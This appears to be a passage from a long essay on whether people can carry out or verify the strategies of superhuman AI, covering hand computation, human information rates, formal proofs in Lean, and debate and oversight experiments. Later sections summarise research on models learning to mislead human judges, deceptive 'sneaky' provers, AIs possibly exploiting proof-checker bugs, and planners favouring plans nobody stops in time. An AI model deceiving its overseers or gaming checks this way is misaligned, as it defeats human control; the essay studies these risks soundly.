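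Players have adopted new openings, a greater willingness to sacrifice, larger bets and, in Pelrine's case, a trap. They have gained much less of the machines' ability to find the right move in a position nobody has seen before. Playing conditions may explain some of this gap. Professionals make many of their errors late in the game, when they are tired and short of time, and the rules don't let them ask a colleague.

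## Whether time, paper and organisation can make up the difference

If people are only slower than machines, they should be able to carry out the same strategies given enough time, paper and colleagues. People carried out long programs by hand before electronic computers, and records survive of how fast they worked and how often they made mistakes.

### Programs worked by hand

In the summer of 1952 Alan Turing played a game of chess by following, on paper, a program that no computer could yet run. He and the economist David Champernowne had written it four years earlier. For each possible move, the program examined every reply, followed captures further, scored the resulting positions and picked the move with the best score. Turing took up to half an hour over each move, and the program lost to his colleague Alick Glennie in 29 moves.

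Programmers who later reconstructed Turing's chess program could not get it to play the recorded game, and they could not explain why until Donald Michie suggested that Turing might not have done all the calculations. Even Turing, who knew the program better than almost anyone, did not follow it faithfully. The program prefers to advance the king's pawn one square, but he opened by advancing it two, probably because that looked obviously better. In a position with 30 legal moves and 30 replies to each, spending half an hour on a move leaves two seconds to calculate each of the 900 scores.

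Organised groups were more reliable. In 1938 the US government set up the Mathematical Tables Project in New York to give work to the unemployed. NIST's *Prehistory*, a short history by the US standards agency, puts the project's staff at about 450 at its peak. Most only added, fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and one or two divided. The workers did not understand negative numbers, so they used black and red pencils. A sign on the wall said that black plus black makes black, red plus red makes red, and any mixture should go to Group 2. The mathematician Gertrude Blanch led the committee that broke each calculation into these small steps.

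Roegel (2017), in *A reconstruction of the Mathematical Tables Project’s table of natural logarithms (1941)*, explains how they produced the logarithms of nearly 100,000 whole numbers to 16 decimal places. They started from an 18th-century table of smaller numbers. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so most new entries needed one addition. For a large prime n, both neighbours are even and therefore have factors, and the staff could use the formula

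ln n ≈ ½ [ln(n − 1) + ln(n + 1)] + 1/(2n² − 1).

They compared most of the table with another author's and found no error in either. Not counting the checks, the work comes to very roughly 2 million single-digit steps.

In 1922, the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson imagined 64,000 people calculating the weather in a hall like a theatre, with a map of the world on its walls. Each group would work on its own part of the map and pass results to its neighbours. A conductor on a pillar in the middle would shine a rosy light on groups that were running ahead and a blue light on those falling behind. In his own trial, Richardson needed about six weeks to calculate six hours of change at two places, and he predicted an enormous rise in air pressure when the real pressure hardly moved. Later researchers attributed the error mainly to the measurements he started from rather than his arithmetic.

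### A thousand tokens by hand

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Suppose a model uses 10^11 of its parameters, or stored numbers, for each token. The time a person would need to do its work by hand depends on several assumptions:

- Each parameter takes two operations, one to multiply it by another number and one to add the product to a running total. This leaves out some smaller tasks, such as comparing the new token with earlier ones.
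- Each operation takes ten seconds, and people work day and night.
- Nobody makes a mistake.
- People who share the work divide it perfectly and lose no time passing on results.

One token then takes 2 × 10^11 operations, or 2 × 10^12 seconds of work.

| Who calculates | One token | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 63,000 years | 63 million years |
| 450 people | 141 years | 141,000 years |
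| A million people | 23 days | 63 years |
| 8 billion people | 4 minutes | 3 days |

A thousand tokens is about a page and a half of English. The assumed size is realistic. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, which describes a model whose parameters anyone can download, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in total, with 104 billion active for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* gives the same total for the model's successor. Kimi K3 also reasons at length before it answers, so an answer of a page and a half may take many thousands of tokens.

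Paper is a minor problem. Each of Kimi K3's parameters uses four bits and can be written as a single character, though some shared scaling factors must be written down too. At 3,000 characters to a page, the model would fill about 1.9 million volumes of 500 pages, compared with 70 million for the solution to limit hold'em. A million people could store the model by keeping about two volumes each.

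The assumption of perfect sharing is a bigger problem. Richardson could divide the weather calculations among groups because the air in one place is affected first by the air next to it. In a language model, the numbers in each layer can depend on all those in the layer before, and Kimi K3 has 93 layers, which people would have to work through in order. Suppose that, with remarkable organisation, they could collect the results of each layer, add them up and send them to everyone who needs them within an hour. That would add nearly four days to each token, so a million people would need 74 years instead of 63 to produce 1,000 tokens. Adding more people would not reduce the time spent sharing results. All 8 billion people could do the arithmetic for 1,000 tokens in only three days, but the sharing would still take more than ten years.

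These figures apply to copying the model's arithmetic, which is the slowest way to get its answers. Most people can write a page and a half about something they know in an hour or two. The 63-year figure matters only for answers that people can't reach in a faster way, and nobody knows how many of a model's answers are like that. People could also compute a smaller network by hand. One with a million parameters needs about 2 million operations, which 450 people could finish in a little over 12 hours.

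### The cost of mistakes

If a person gets a fraction p of all steps wrong, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of completing n steps without one is

(1 − p)^n.

If people make one mistake in every 10,000 steps (an assumed rate, not a measured one), their chance of finishing without a mistake is 90 percent for 1,000 steps, 37 percent for 10,000, and about 1 in 22,000 for 100,000. At that rate, they would make about 20 million mistakes in computing a single token.

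Repetition reduces mistakes quickly. Several people could do each step separately and repeat it whenever they disagree, so a mistake would get through only if they all made the same one. If people who get the same step wrong write down the same wrong number one time in ten, each extra person makes undetected mistakes 100,000 times rarer. Two people would leave about 200 undetected mistakes per token. Three would leave about two in the whole 1,000-token answer, and four would almost certainly leave none. Having four people do each step quadruples the work, so a million people would need about 250 years, not counting the time spent on messages.

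The assumption of independence can fail because a smudged digit or an unclear instruction can mislead everyone in the same way. The Mathematical Tables Project therefore did more than repeat its sums. The US National Security Agency's historical note *The Mathematical Tables Project* describes a separate group that checked for errors. According to Roegel, the staff also looked at the differences between neighbouring entries, which should change smoothly. In the list of squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36, the gaps grow by 2 each time. If someone copies 16 as 17, the gaps become 3, 5, 8, 8 and 11, and the mistake is obvious.

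Another check used sums of ten entries. Half of the volumes contained the logarithms of numbers 10,000 times smaller than those in the other half, so corresponding sums had to differ by ten times the logarithm of 10,000. People working through a neural network could do something similar. If ten people apply ten different sets of parameters to the same incoming numbers, an eleventh can add the ten sets together beforehand and apply the total to those numbers. Before any rounding, the eleventh result should equal the sum of the other ten. This adds about a tenth more multiplication and catches every mistake except those that cancel out.

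The project started from an older table that had been made without such checks. Isaac Wolfram, a Dutch artillery lieutenant, had spent six years on it and left out six logarithms because he fell ill. The project found that 13 of the table's more than 3,000 entries were wrong in the first 20 decimal places, mostly because of misprints.

Some calculations also tolerate mistakes. A model that still works when its parameters are rounded to 16 possible values would probably choose the same token after a few small errors. But in a chess ending where only one move wins, a small error could lead to the wrong move. On balance, mistakes make hand calculation several times more work but do not rule it out, and the number of steps is a greater obstacle.

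### Ten bits a second

The ten seconds for each operation was a guess, but another estimate of human speed doesn't depend on it. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected measurements of how much information people use when they act, and put the usual rate at about 10 bits a second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A fast typist produces ten characters a second, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. A champion at solving the Rubik's Cube blindfolded inspected the cube for 5.5 seconds. Identifying one of its positions takes 65 bits, so the champion took in about 12 bits a second. The rate was 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits, 18 for memorising a pack of cards, and between 28 and 50 for reading and recognising objects, which had the highest rates.

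The parameters Kimi K3 uses for one token contain about 4 × 10^11 bits. At 10 bits a second, a person would need about 1,300 years to take them in, even if the arithmetic took no time. At 45 bits a second, the top of the range for reading, it would take nearly 300 years.

Critics think the figure leaves out most of what the nervous system does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told Zimmer (2024), who reported on the research for The New York Times, that including the unconscious signals for standing and walking would give a far higher rate. Paradromics, which develops brain implants and so has an interest in the question, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second, assuming 14 groups of joints with ten possible positions each, described ten times a second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) attributes the disagreement to what the measure counts. It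 notes that hitting a different key counts as information, while hitting the same key harder does not, because the text stays the same.

These objections matter for physical skills. If a machine found a better way to ski, a person might carry out much of it without conscious thought. But people can't use their sense of balance for conscious tasks such as multiplication, and for those tasks Sauerbrei called the argument "pretty airtight".

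People who direct machines instead of imitating them face a similar limit. *Leverage Laws* (2026), an analysis of how people work with AI agents, estimates that a person can convey at most about 20 bits a second to an agent, the speed of speech. People can take in information faster than that, for example from a well-designed diagram.

A commenter on an AI safety forum has used these rates to calculate an upper limit on the "steering power" of all humanity. Ten billion people at 50 bits a second each could make at most 500 gigabits of choices a second. The commenter suggests that people might be unable to keep meaningful control over a hostile AI system with more steering power than that, but admits that the idea has flaws, including that people can amplify their choices with tools.

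The ceiling also assumes that everybody's actions are independent, but millions of people do much the same thing at the same time. More fundamentally, bits measure how many alternatives a choice rules out, not how much depends on it. A decision about whether to launch a missile is one bit, while a fast typist produces ten bits a second. By Zimmer's figure of 5 million bits a second for high-definition video, 100,000 films playing at once would reach the ceiling without controlling anything. The ceiling is a useful reminder of how slowly people act, but we can't tell from it who would win a conflict.

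### Strategies that can wait

Specifying one of 30 possible chess moves takes about five bits of information, so a player can make a chosen move in almost no time. The obstacle is working out which move to make, and how serious it is depends on how much time the opponent or the situation allows.

If a machine finds a mathematical proof that takes people ten years to work through, the proof will be just as valid at the end. People can also take their time over a design for a bridge or an engine, though delay may be expensive. The defenders of universality have their strongest case here, because people can stop, look for a shorter route and correct their mistakes.

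Some deadlines leave enough time for calculation by hand. Astronomers expected Halley's comet to return around 1758, and Alexis Clairaut, Jérôme Lalande and Nicole-Reine Lepaute spent about half a year working out how Jupiter and Saturn had delayed it. Their prediction, published in November 1758, was wrong by about a month, but they finished before the comet passed the Sun. They succeeded because the comet took 76 years to complete an orbit and three people were enough to do the calculation.

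A weather forecast is useful only if it is finished before the weather arrives. Richardson's 64,000 people would have just kept pace with the weather, taking a day to forecast a day ahead. Finishing that forecast in an hour would have required about 24 times as many people, provided that the work could be divided that finely.

People can sometimes meet a deadline by doing the work in advance. A navigator can look up a logarithm in a few seconds because other people spent months calculating the table. But whoever makes the table must know which questions will come up. That is possible for logarithms and for chess endings with few pieces, but not for a war or a financial crisis, where the list of possible situations has no obvious end.

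Delay does more harm when there is an opponent, who can act while people are still working out a reply. If a rival acts every minute and a committee needs a day for each reply, every reply will be 1,440 moves out of date. Zheng and Meister argue that people manage with 10 bits a second because their surroundings usually change slowly enough, and compare a person in faster surroundings to a snail crossing a motorway. People design some surroundings, such as roads and junctions, to suit human drivers. In tournaments of the computer game StarCraft, organisers let programs play against people only if the programs are slowed to a human rate of action. People can therefore sometimes compete with a faster opponent by setting the pace of the contest, but only where they can enforce the rules.

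### What an organisation can carry out

One person can follow only one line of thought at a time. According to Zheng and Meister, even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. An organisation can follow thousands of lines at once, keep records that outlast its members and give each part of a task to someone who is good at it.

An organisation can also do things that none of its members understand. NIST reports that the Mathematical Tables Project did calculations for the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and that the workers did not know what the calculations were for. Some workers who could only add positive numbers were helping to calculate functions they had never heard of.

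But someone had to divide the work into worksheets, and Blanch could do that because she understood the mathematics. A machine's program already comes in small steps, so an organisation could follow them without someone like her, at the speeds in the table. To go faster, it would need someone who understood how the parts of the strategy fit together and could divide it into larger tasks that suit people, such as "find out what the competitor plans".

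*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a forum post about which AI abilities would be most dangerous, compares machines with "the best groups of humans" rather than with individuals. It lists skills such as persuading people, building coalitions and adjusting plans over several years. Companies, armies and governments already do these things without relying on arithmetic. An organisation might therefore carry out a machine's political or commercial strategy reasonably well if the machine explained its aims and main steps in advance.

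A human organisation would have more difficulty with a strategy that depends on many details at once. Suppose a million people report through six levels of managers, each supervising ten others. A report that goes to the top and comes back as an order changes hands 12 times, which takes nearly two weeks if each step takes a day. If each manager passes up only as much as one subordinate reported, the person at the top receives only a hundred-thousandth of what the people at the bottom reported. That is enough if the managers know what to look for. But if the strategy's next move depends on an odd combination of facts from distant departments, probably nobody will notice the combination.

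Organisations save time partly by letting people at the bottom act without asking first. An army, for example, can give its officers an aim and leave the details to them. But if a machine sets the aim, the officers still use their own judgement about how to achieve it, and their decisions may differ from the moves the machine would have computed.

Better ways of working together can raise the limit. A commenter on the same forum post asks whether the standard of the best human groups will keep moving, and someone replies with the example of crowdfunding, an invention that suddenly made new kinds of coordination possible. Another commenter expects AI systems that are good at strategy to have only a limited advantage at first, because their human competitors will be using other AI tools. That may well be right, but an organisation that depends on those tools to keep up is no longer acting unaided.

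## Whether people can check what they could not have produced

An organisation too slow to work out a machine's answer may still be able to check it. Checking should be easiest in mathematics, because a reader who accepts every step of a proof has to accept its conclusion. But a proof can be too long for anyone to read, and people have disagreed for half a century about what such a proof is worth.

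### A proof too long to survey

After Heawood found the flaw in Kempe's argument, nobody proved that four colours are enough for any map until Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken did so in 1976, using a computer. If some maps need five colours, one of them must have the fewest countries. Appel and Haken listed almost 2,000 arrangements of neighbouring countries and showed that this smallest map would contain at least one of them. They also showed that a map containing any of these arrangements can't be the smallest, because a smaller map would need five colours too. So no map needs five colours. They drew up the list largely by hand, but a computer spent about 1,200 hours testing the arrangements, and no reader could repeat that work on paper.

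In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether the computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem gives mathematical knowledge. He thought a proof had to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read and confirm all of it. Nobody had surveyed this one, so he concluded that people believed the theorem partly because of an experiment with a machine, much as they believe results in physics.

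Mathematicians already relied on much work they had not checked themselves, a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem was short enough for anyone to survey, but it was wrong. Tymoczko was right that reading a proof differs from trusting a machine, but which deserves more confidence depends on how reliable the machine is. In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a version of the proof in which a general-purpose proof checker confirmed every step, including the part Appel and Haken had left to their own program.

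### What a proof checker does

According to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the most widely adopted proof checker is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving that software is correct. A person or an AI system writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean's formal language. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows one of a fixed set of logical rules. Lean accepts the theorem only if every step is valid. This check doesn't require understanding why the proof works, just as judging a cube competition doesn't require knowing how a competitor found the solution.

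A formal proof allows no gaps, so steps that people see at a glance can take a lot of work to prove. In *Complexity and Lean* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of a classic proof he had presented in full the year before. The proof relies on the fact that a computer can quickly combine strings of bits using two simple operations. He hadn't mentioned this fact because it is "so painfully obviously true", but proving it formally is very complicated.

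The length of a formal proof is a poor measure of how hard its ideas are. Mathematicians have understood the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since the 1990s, yet Anthropic's formal version has 13 million lines. When Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London tried to check it, his own machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores.

Buzzard tells this story in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. He lists four questions to ask about a formal proof, especially one that an AI system wrote. Does the formal statement match the theorem in ordinary language? Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process it without errors? Does the code prove that statement? And does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel? Software can largely answer the last three, but the first needs someone who knows what the theorem was supposed to mean.

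According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of at least 3. Buzzard gives a two-line formal version that looks right but lets a, b and c be any of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false. Lean would accept it as a meaningful statement, but nobody could prove it. A wrong definition that makes a famous theorem easy to prove is more dangerous, because the kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

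An expert can spot the zero in seconds, but some statements are much longer. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them in a library that AI wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is fairly good evidence, because a mistake in such an exact list would probably make the theorem false. It would be weaker if something had led the system to choose convenient definitions.

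### Hundreds of papers in a day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, with progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, Retraction Watch, 2026). A sign error had invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three did. This fits the idea that formal proofs are safer, although three papers are too few to show it. Readers also had to check what the code covered. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. People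 could check the papers, but more than a month after the release, nobody had yet put all four questions to many of them. Buzzard saw no reason to expect failures.

Code that proves the right theorem may still not verify the written proof that accompanies it. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, an issue of a newsletter on AI and science, describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that OpenAI's computer-checked Lean proof does not correspond to its written one. The theorem is true either way, but someone who reads the written proof to learn why is studying an argument that the computer did not check.

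### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, sets a precise limit on how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI system Claude. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no written paper. One person reading a line a minute for eight hours a day would need about 97 years to finish it.

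A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Experts had already stated the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, so nobody had to trust the machine's own definitions. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the proved theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein reports his own check of all 175,187 files. The results rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

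The number of checkers matters because of the fourth question. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, including in Lean's kernel. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had never seen one do so unless someone asked it to, but developers took the possibility seriously. There are now 36 checkers, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in all the others. Breitner also created one with a formal proof that it can never accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. For the Riemann proof, the communities ran these programs on an exported file that could not execute malicious code. They could therefore trust the result without trusting Claude, which is also the aim of the interactive proofs that theorists study.

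Understanding the proof took longer. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a result about fluids without friction, which had a readable proof. A proof about Navier–Stokes was second because its general strategy was clear but the paper needed more work. The Riemann proof was last because it existed only in Lean.

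Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to it with the help of three AI systems. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality. It doesn't prove that inequality but reduces it to thirteen further hypotheses, and relies on the Lean code for the rest. On 2 December the mathematician Olga Holtz published a much shorter derivation, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026), which also leaves out a crucial bound. Both accounts explain how the argument fits together without giving all of it.

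So people could be practically certain that the hypothesis was true before they could explain why. Tymoczko's question therefore needs two answers, because a formal proof can give people good reason to believe a theorem without helping them do more mathematics. If many independent checkers accept the proof, the reason is at least as good as the one given by most proofs that people have read. But the proof doesn't give what mathematicians usually want, such as an idea they can use on the next problem. *After Math* (2026), by the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, discusses comparisons between AI's successes in mathematics and its earlier victories in chess and Go. One difference is that people can keep using a theorem they have checked without the machine that proved it, whereas a chess player needs the engine again for the next position.

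### Results that shrink

People sometimes find a much shorter version of a machine's result once they know that it exists. In late October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many results in computer science had relied on. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a problem with n on-off switches and a list of conditions, each naming three switches and a required position for each. The goal is to set the switches so that every condition has at least one switch in its required position. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero, so that adding a certain number of switches always doubles the work.

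The exponent of OpenAI's algorithm grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, roughly as n × log log n / √(log n). The algorithm came with a machine-checked Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound. Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that within days Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted follow-up proofs that gave up the best possible bound for simplicity. Fortnow recommends O'Donnell's to anyone who wants to understand the result. Anthropic also published a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), with a label that gives the level of human understanding as "some parts".

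This is good evidence for Christiano's view. Complexity theorists had failed for decades to find such an algorithm, yet some of them could explain one within a week of seeing it.

The Riemann proof shrank even faster. Within five days of its release, someone had cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a report on the Czech website Root.cz. At a minute a line, reading it would take about five months instead of 97 years. A first version can evidently be hundreds of times longer than necessary, so its length is weak evidence of whether people will eventually follow the argument. But mathematicians were using AI to understand these results, and nobody knows how long that would have taken without it.

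Other proofs are still too long for a person to read. In 1997 mathematicians reduced the four-colour proof to 633 arrangements, but it still needed a computer. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled a question about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with 3² + 4² = 5². They showed that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour, but that the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. Someone with the colouring and a list of the roughly 9,500 triples could check the first claim in a few days. The proof of the second took up 200 terabytes because it works through an enormous number of cases, and nobody has found an argument that avoids them.

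### Human judges and hidden stories

Most advice comes without a formal proof, so people have to judge the argument itself. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had tried to prove the same hypothesis without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Leike's principle worked well here, because an expert who knows where a suspected error is can check it without searching all 940 pages.

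Researchers have tested more systematically whether people can judge answers they could not have produced, and the first results were discouraging. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues asked people hard questions about long texts they had too little time to read, and gave them arguments for two competing answers. The arguments did not help, even when each side could reply to the other.

Longer debates worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues asked people to choose between two answers to questions about stories they could not see. These judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate between two people who had read the story, and 74 percent of the time after hearing from only one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with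 More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). People then chose correctly 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help.

Those are large gains, but the judges' ignorance was unusually easy to remedy. They could not see the story, but they would have understood it. A debater could quote the decisive sentence, and the judge could tell that the quotation was genuine. Yudkowsky's 11th-century householder had no such sentence to look for, because nobody at the time knew the missing fact.

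*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Salman Rahman and colleagues, tested people on disputed claims about COVID-19. People who watched two AI systems debate a claim judged it correctly about 10 percentage points more often than those who talked to one AI adviser. The gain was about 15 points for people with mainstream beliefs about the pandemic and only 5 for sceptics. Even with the debates, human judges were right only about 70 percent of the time, which is far too low for approving anything dangerous.

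The form of help also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Rishub Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. When the assistant showed its verdict, its confidence and an explanation, people relied on it too much. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only the search results and evidence it had found, so an assistant seems safest when it gives people something they can check themselves.

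None of these experiments shows what happens when the machine is much more capable than the person. Joshua Engels and colleagues studied this indirectly in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), using weaker language models in place of people. They rated the models the way chess players are rated and considered a gap of 400 points, at which the weaker player would be expected to score about one point in every eleven games. They estimated that, even with the best chain of intermediate models helping to check, oversight would succeed 52 percent of the time in a debate game and 10 percent of the time in a game about finding a hidden back door in a program. Real people may do better or worse than these models, but the difference between the two games suggests that success in debates would not carry over to a search for sabotage.

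### Training models to write answers people can check

Developers can also train a model to make its work easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school mathematics problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They rewarded a larger model, the prover, for solutions that the verifier accepted. These had to be correct when the prover played a "helpful" role and wrong when it played a "sneaky" one. After each round, they retrained the verifier on the new solutions, so it learned to detect the latest wrong ones.

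The researchers then gave people a limited time to judge solutions. Although only the small verifier had taken part in the training, people became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions as training went on, and less accurate on the sneaky prover's. The method makes honest work easier to check, but it also produces a prover skilled at deception, so developers have to be sure which prover they are using.

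Without such training, checking can get harder as models improve. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers, people made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging its solutions. But the model that wrote checkable solutions got fewer problems right, so a developer who wants the strongest model has a reason to skip this kind of training.

Rewarding a model for pleasing its judges can make them worse at catching its errors. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this on reading questions and programming problems in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). The training made the model no better at the tasks, but people who had up to ten minutes to judge an answer became more likely to accept wrong ones, by 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming. Nobody had told the model to deceive. Its programs, for example, became harder to read, which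 made their errors harder to find.

Both experiments used old models and tasks that a person with more time could have solved. The researchers could measure the judges' mistakes only because they knew the right answers.

### Work without an answer key

Much useful work, such as a research report or a business plan, has no single right answer, so someone has to read it and decide how good it is. Experts can grade it against the standard they would expect of a colleague.

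Hand grading is expensive, and language models are not a safe substitute because they tend to give their own output higher grades. Experts grading superhuman work would also lose the advantage of knowing how to do the task equally well themselves.

Automatic tests take less work than human review, but they only cover what someone thought to test. In August 2025 METR, which evaluates AI systems, compared the two methods on 18 real software tasks. An early-2025 model passed the automatic tests on 38 percent of them. When people reviewed its code, none of it was ready for use, often because documentation or further tests were missing. Today's models are far better, but passing the tests still doesn't show that a model has done the whole job.

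Longer tasks are harder to use as tests. METR measures a model by the length of the tasks it completes about half the time, where length is how long the task takes skilled people. That length has been doubling within months. Once the tasks take weeks, a skilled person has to spend weeks on each one to provide a comparison. Tasks whose results are hard to score also need expert graders.

### Which strategies people can check

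People can check a strategy most easily when it comes with evidence that is quick to verify or when they can see the result before anything depends on it. Once experts agree on the statement being proved, simple programs can check a formal proof, even one with millions of lines. People can also easily check a solution to a Rubik's cube, a design that engineers can test safely, or a software repair that anyone can undo.

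A whole strategy usually takes more work to check than a single plan, but people may not have to repeat the search that produced it. For example, they can check a chess endgame table one entry at a time. Suppose an entry lists a forced mate in nine single moves, counting both sides, with the attacker to move. It is consistent if one of the attacker's moves leads to an entry of eight and none leads to a smaller number. On the defender's turn, every move must lead to a forced mate, and the longest must be one less than the entry. If all the checkmates are right and every entry passes this kind of test, including a similar one for draws, the whole table is correct. At five minutes an entry, one person would need about 114 years to check Thompson's 4 million entries for queen against rook. The 450 workers of the Mathematical Tables Project could have checked them in about three months.

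When people can't check every situation, they can test a strategy on some of them. If it succeeds in 3,000 independent trials without a failure, they can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 similar cases. To show that it fails less than once in a million, they would need 3 million such trials. These estimates apply only to cases like the ones tested. KataGo had beaten strong players in many games before anyone found the ring attack, because nobody had played that way. An opponent looks for cases that the trials left out, and a system that recognises a trial may behave differently in real use.

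For some strategies, none of these checks is available. A thirty-year plan to reorganise a country's economy has no agreed formal goal, and the country cannot run it 3,000 times. By the time the results are clear, it may be too late to choose another plan. People can still check the arithmetic, reject steps that are plainly illegal or dangerous, and ask a rival system for objections. If the plan relies on a discovery about human behaviour, they can test that separately. But if its success depends on how thousands of decisions fit together, they would have to approve it largely on the planner's record with other plans.

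## What the limits mean for keeping humans in the loop

A person can supervise a machine by carrying out its advice, approving each step before the machine takes it, judging the results afterwards, or setting its goals and limits. People can do some of these jobs even when they could never carry out the machine's strategy unaided. For example, a driver with a navigation app can pick the destination, follow the directions and tell on arrival whether this is the right place, without being able to work out the fastest route.

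### Machines that only give advice

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. People would carry out whatever an oracle recommended. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought a different design, which he called a tool, would be much safer. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of part of his 2012 essay, compares it to Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can follow that route, change the settings or ignore it. An agent would start with the same calculation but then carry out the best-scoring action itself. Karnofsky argues that a program whose last step is to report a calculation has no reason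 to deceive anyone, because it isn't trying to bring the action about.

People can often carry out advice because they only need to follow a plan. If a driver misses a turn, the navigation app finds a new route in a second, but a surgeon whose patient suddenly starts bleeding may not have time to ask for another plan. A person who follows directions adds protection only if they can also judge the directions. Drivers can judge a route because they know what roads are and where they want to go.

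Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) gives two cases in which people could not check a machine's recommendation. If someone asked Deep Blue why they should move a pawn, the full answer would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a machine recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people could not even confirm that the protein would fold into the predicted shape. The second example is weaker now because a laboratory can make and test the protein, and other programs now predict protein shapes well.

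Yudkowsky uses a reader's example to argue that requiring plans that people understand is not enough. A patient asks a machine for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and it answers that death is certain and close. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. The patient fully understood the answer, but the machine had chosen it for its effect.

In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong describes the best plan for a large goal, such as curing all diseases, as a long list of emails to send, laboratories to fund and commands to type. He thinks the main difficulty is that people would choose between such plans by reading the machine's summaries, which they could not check against plans they didn't understand. He also points out that people would abandon a plan that visibly went wrong halfway through. A planner that took this into account would favour plans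 that nobody wants to stop until it is too late.

One reader objected that Armstrong assumes an opaque machine, while Karnofsky was probably imagining one whose reasoning people could inspect. That is a fair reading of Karnofsky's comparison with Google Maps, but nobody can inspect a large neural network's reasoning in the same way.

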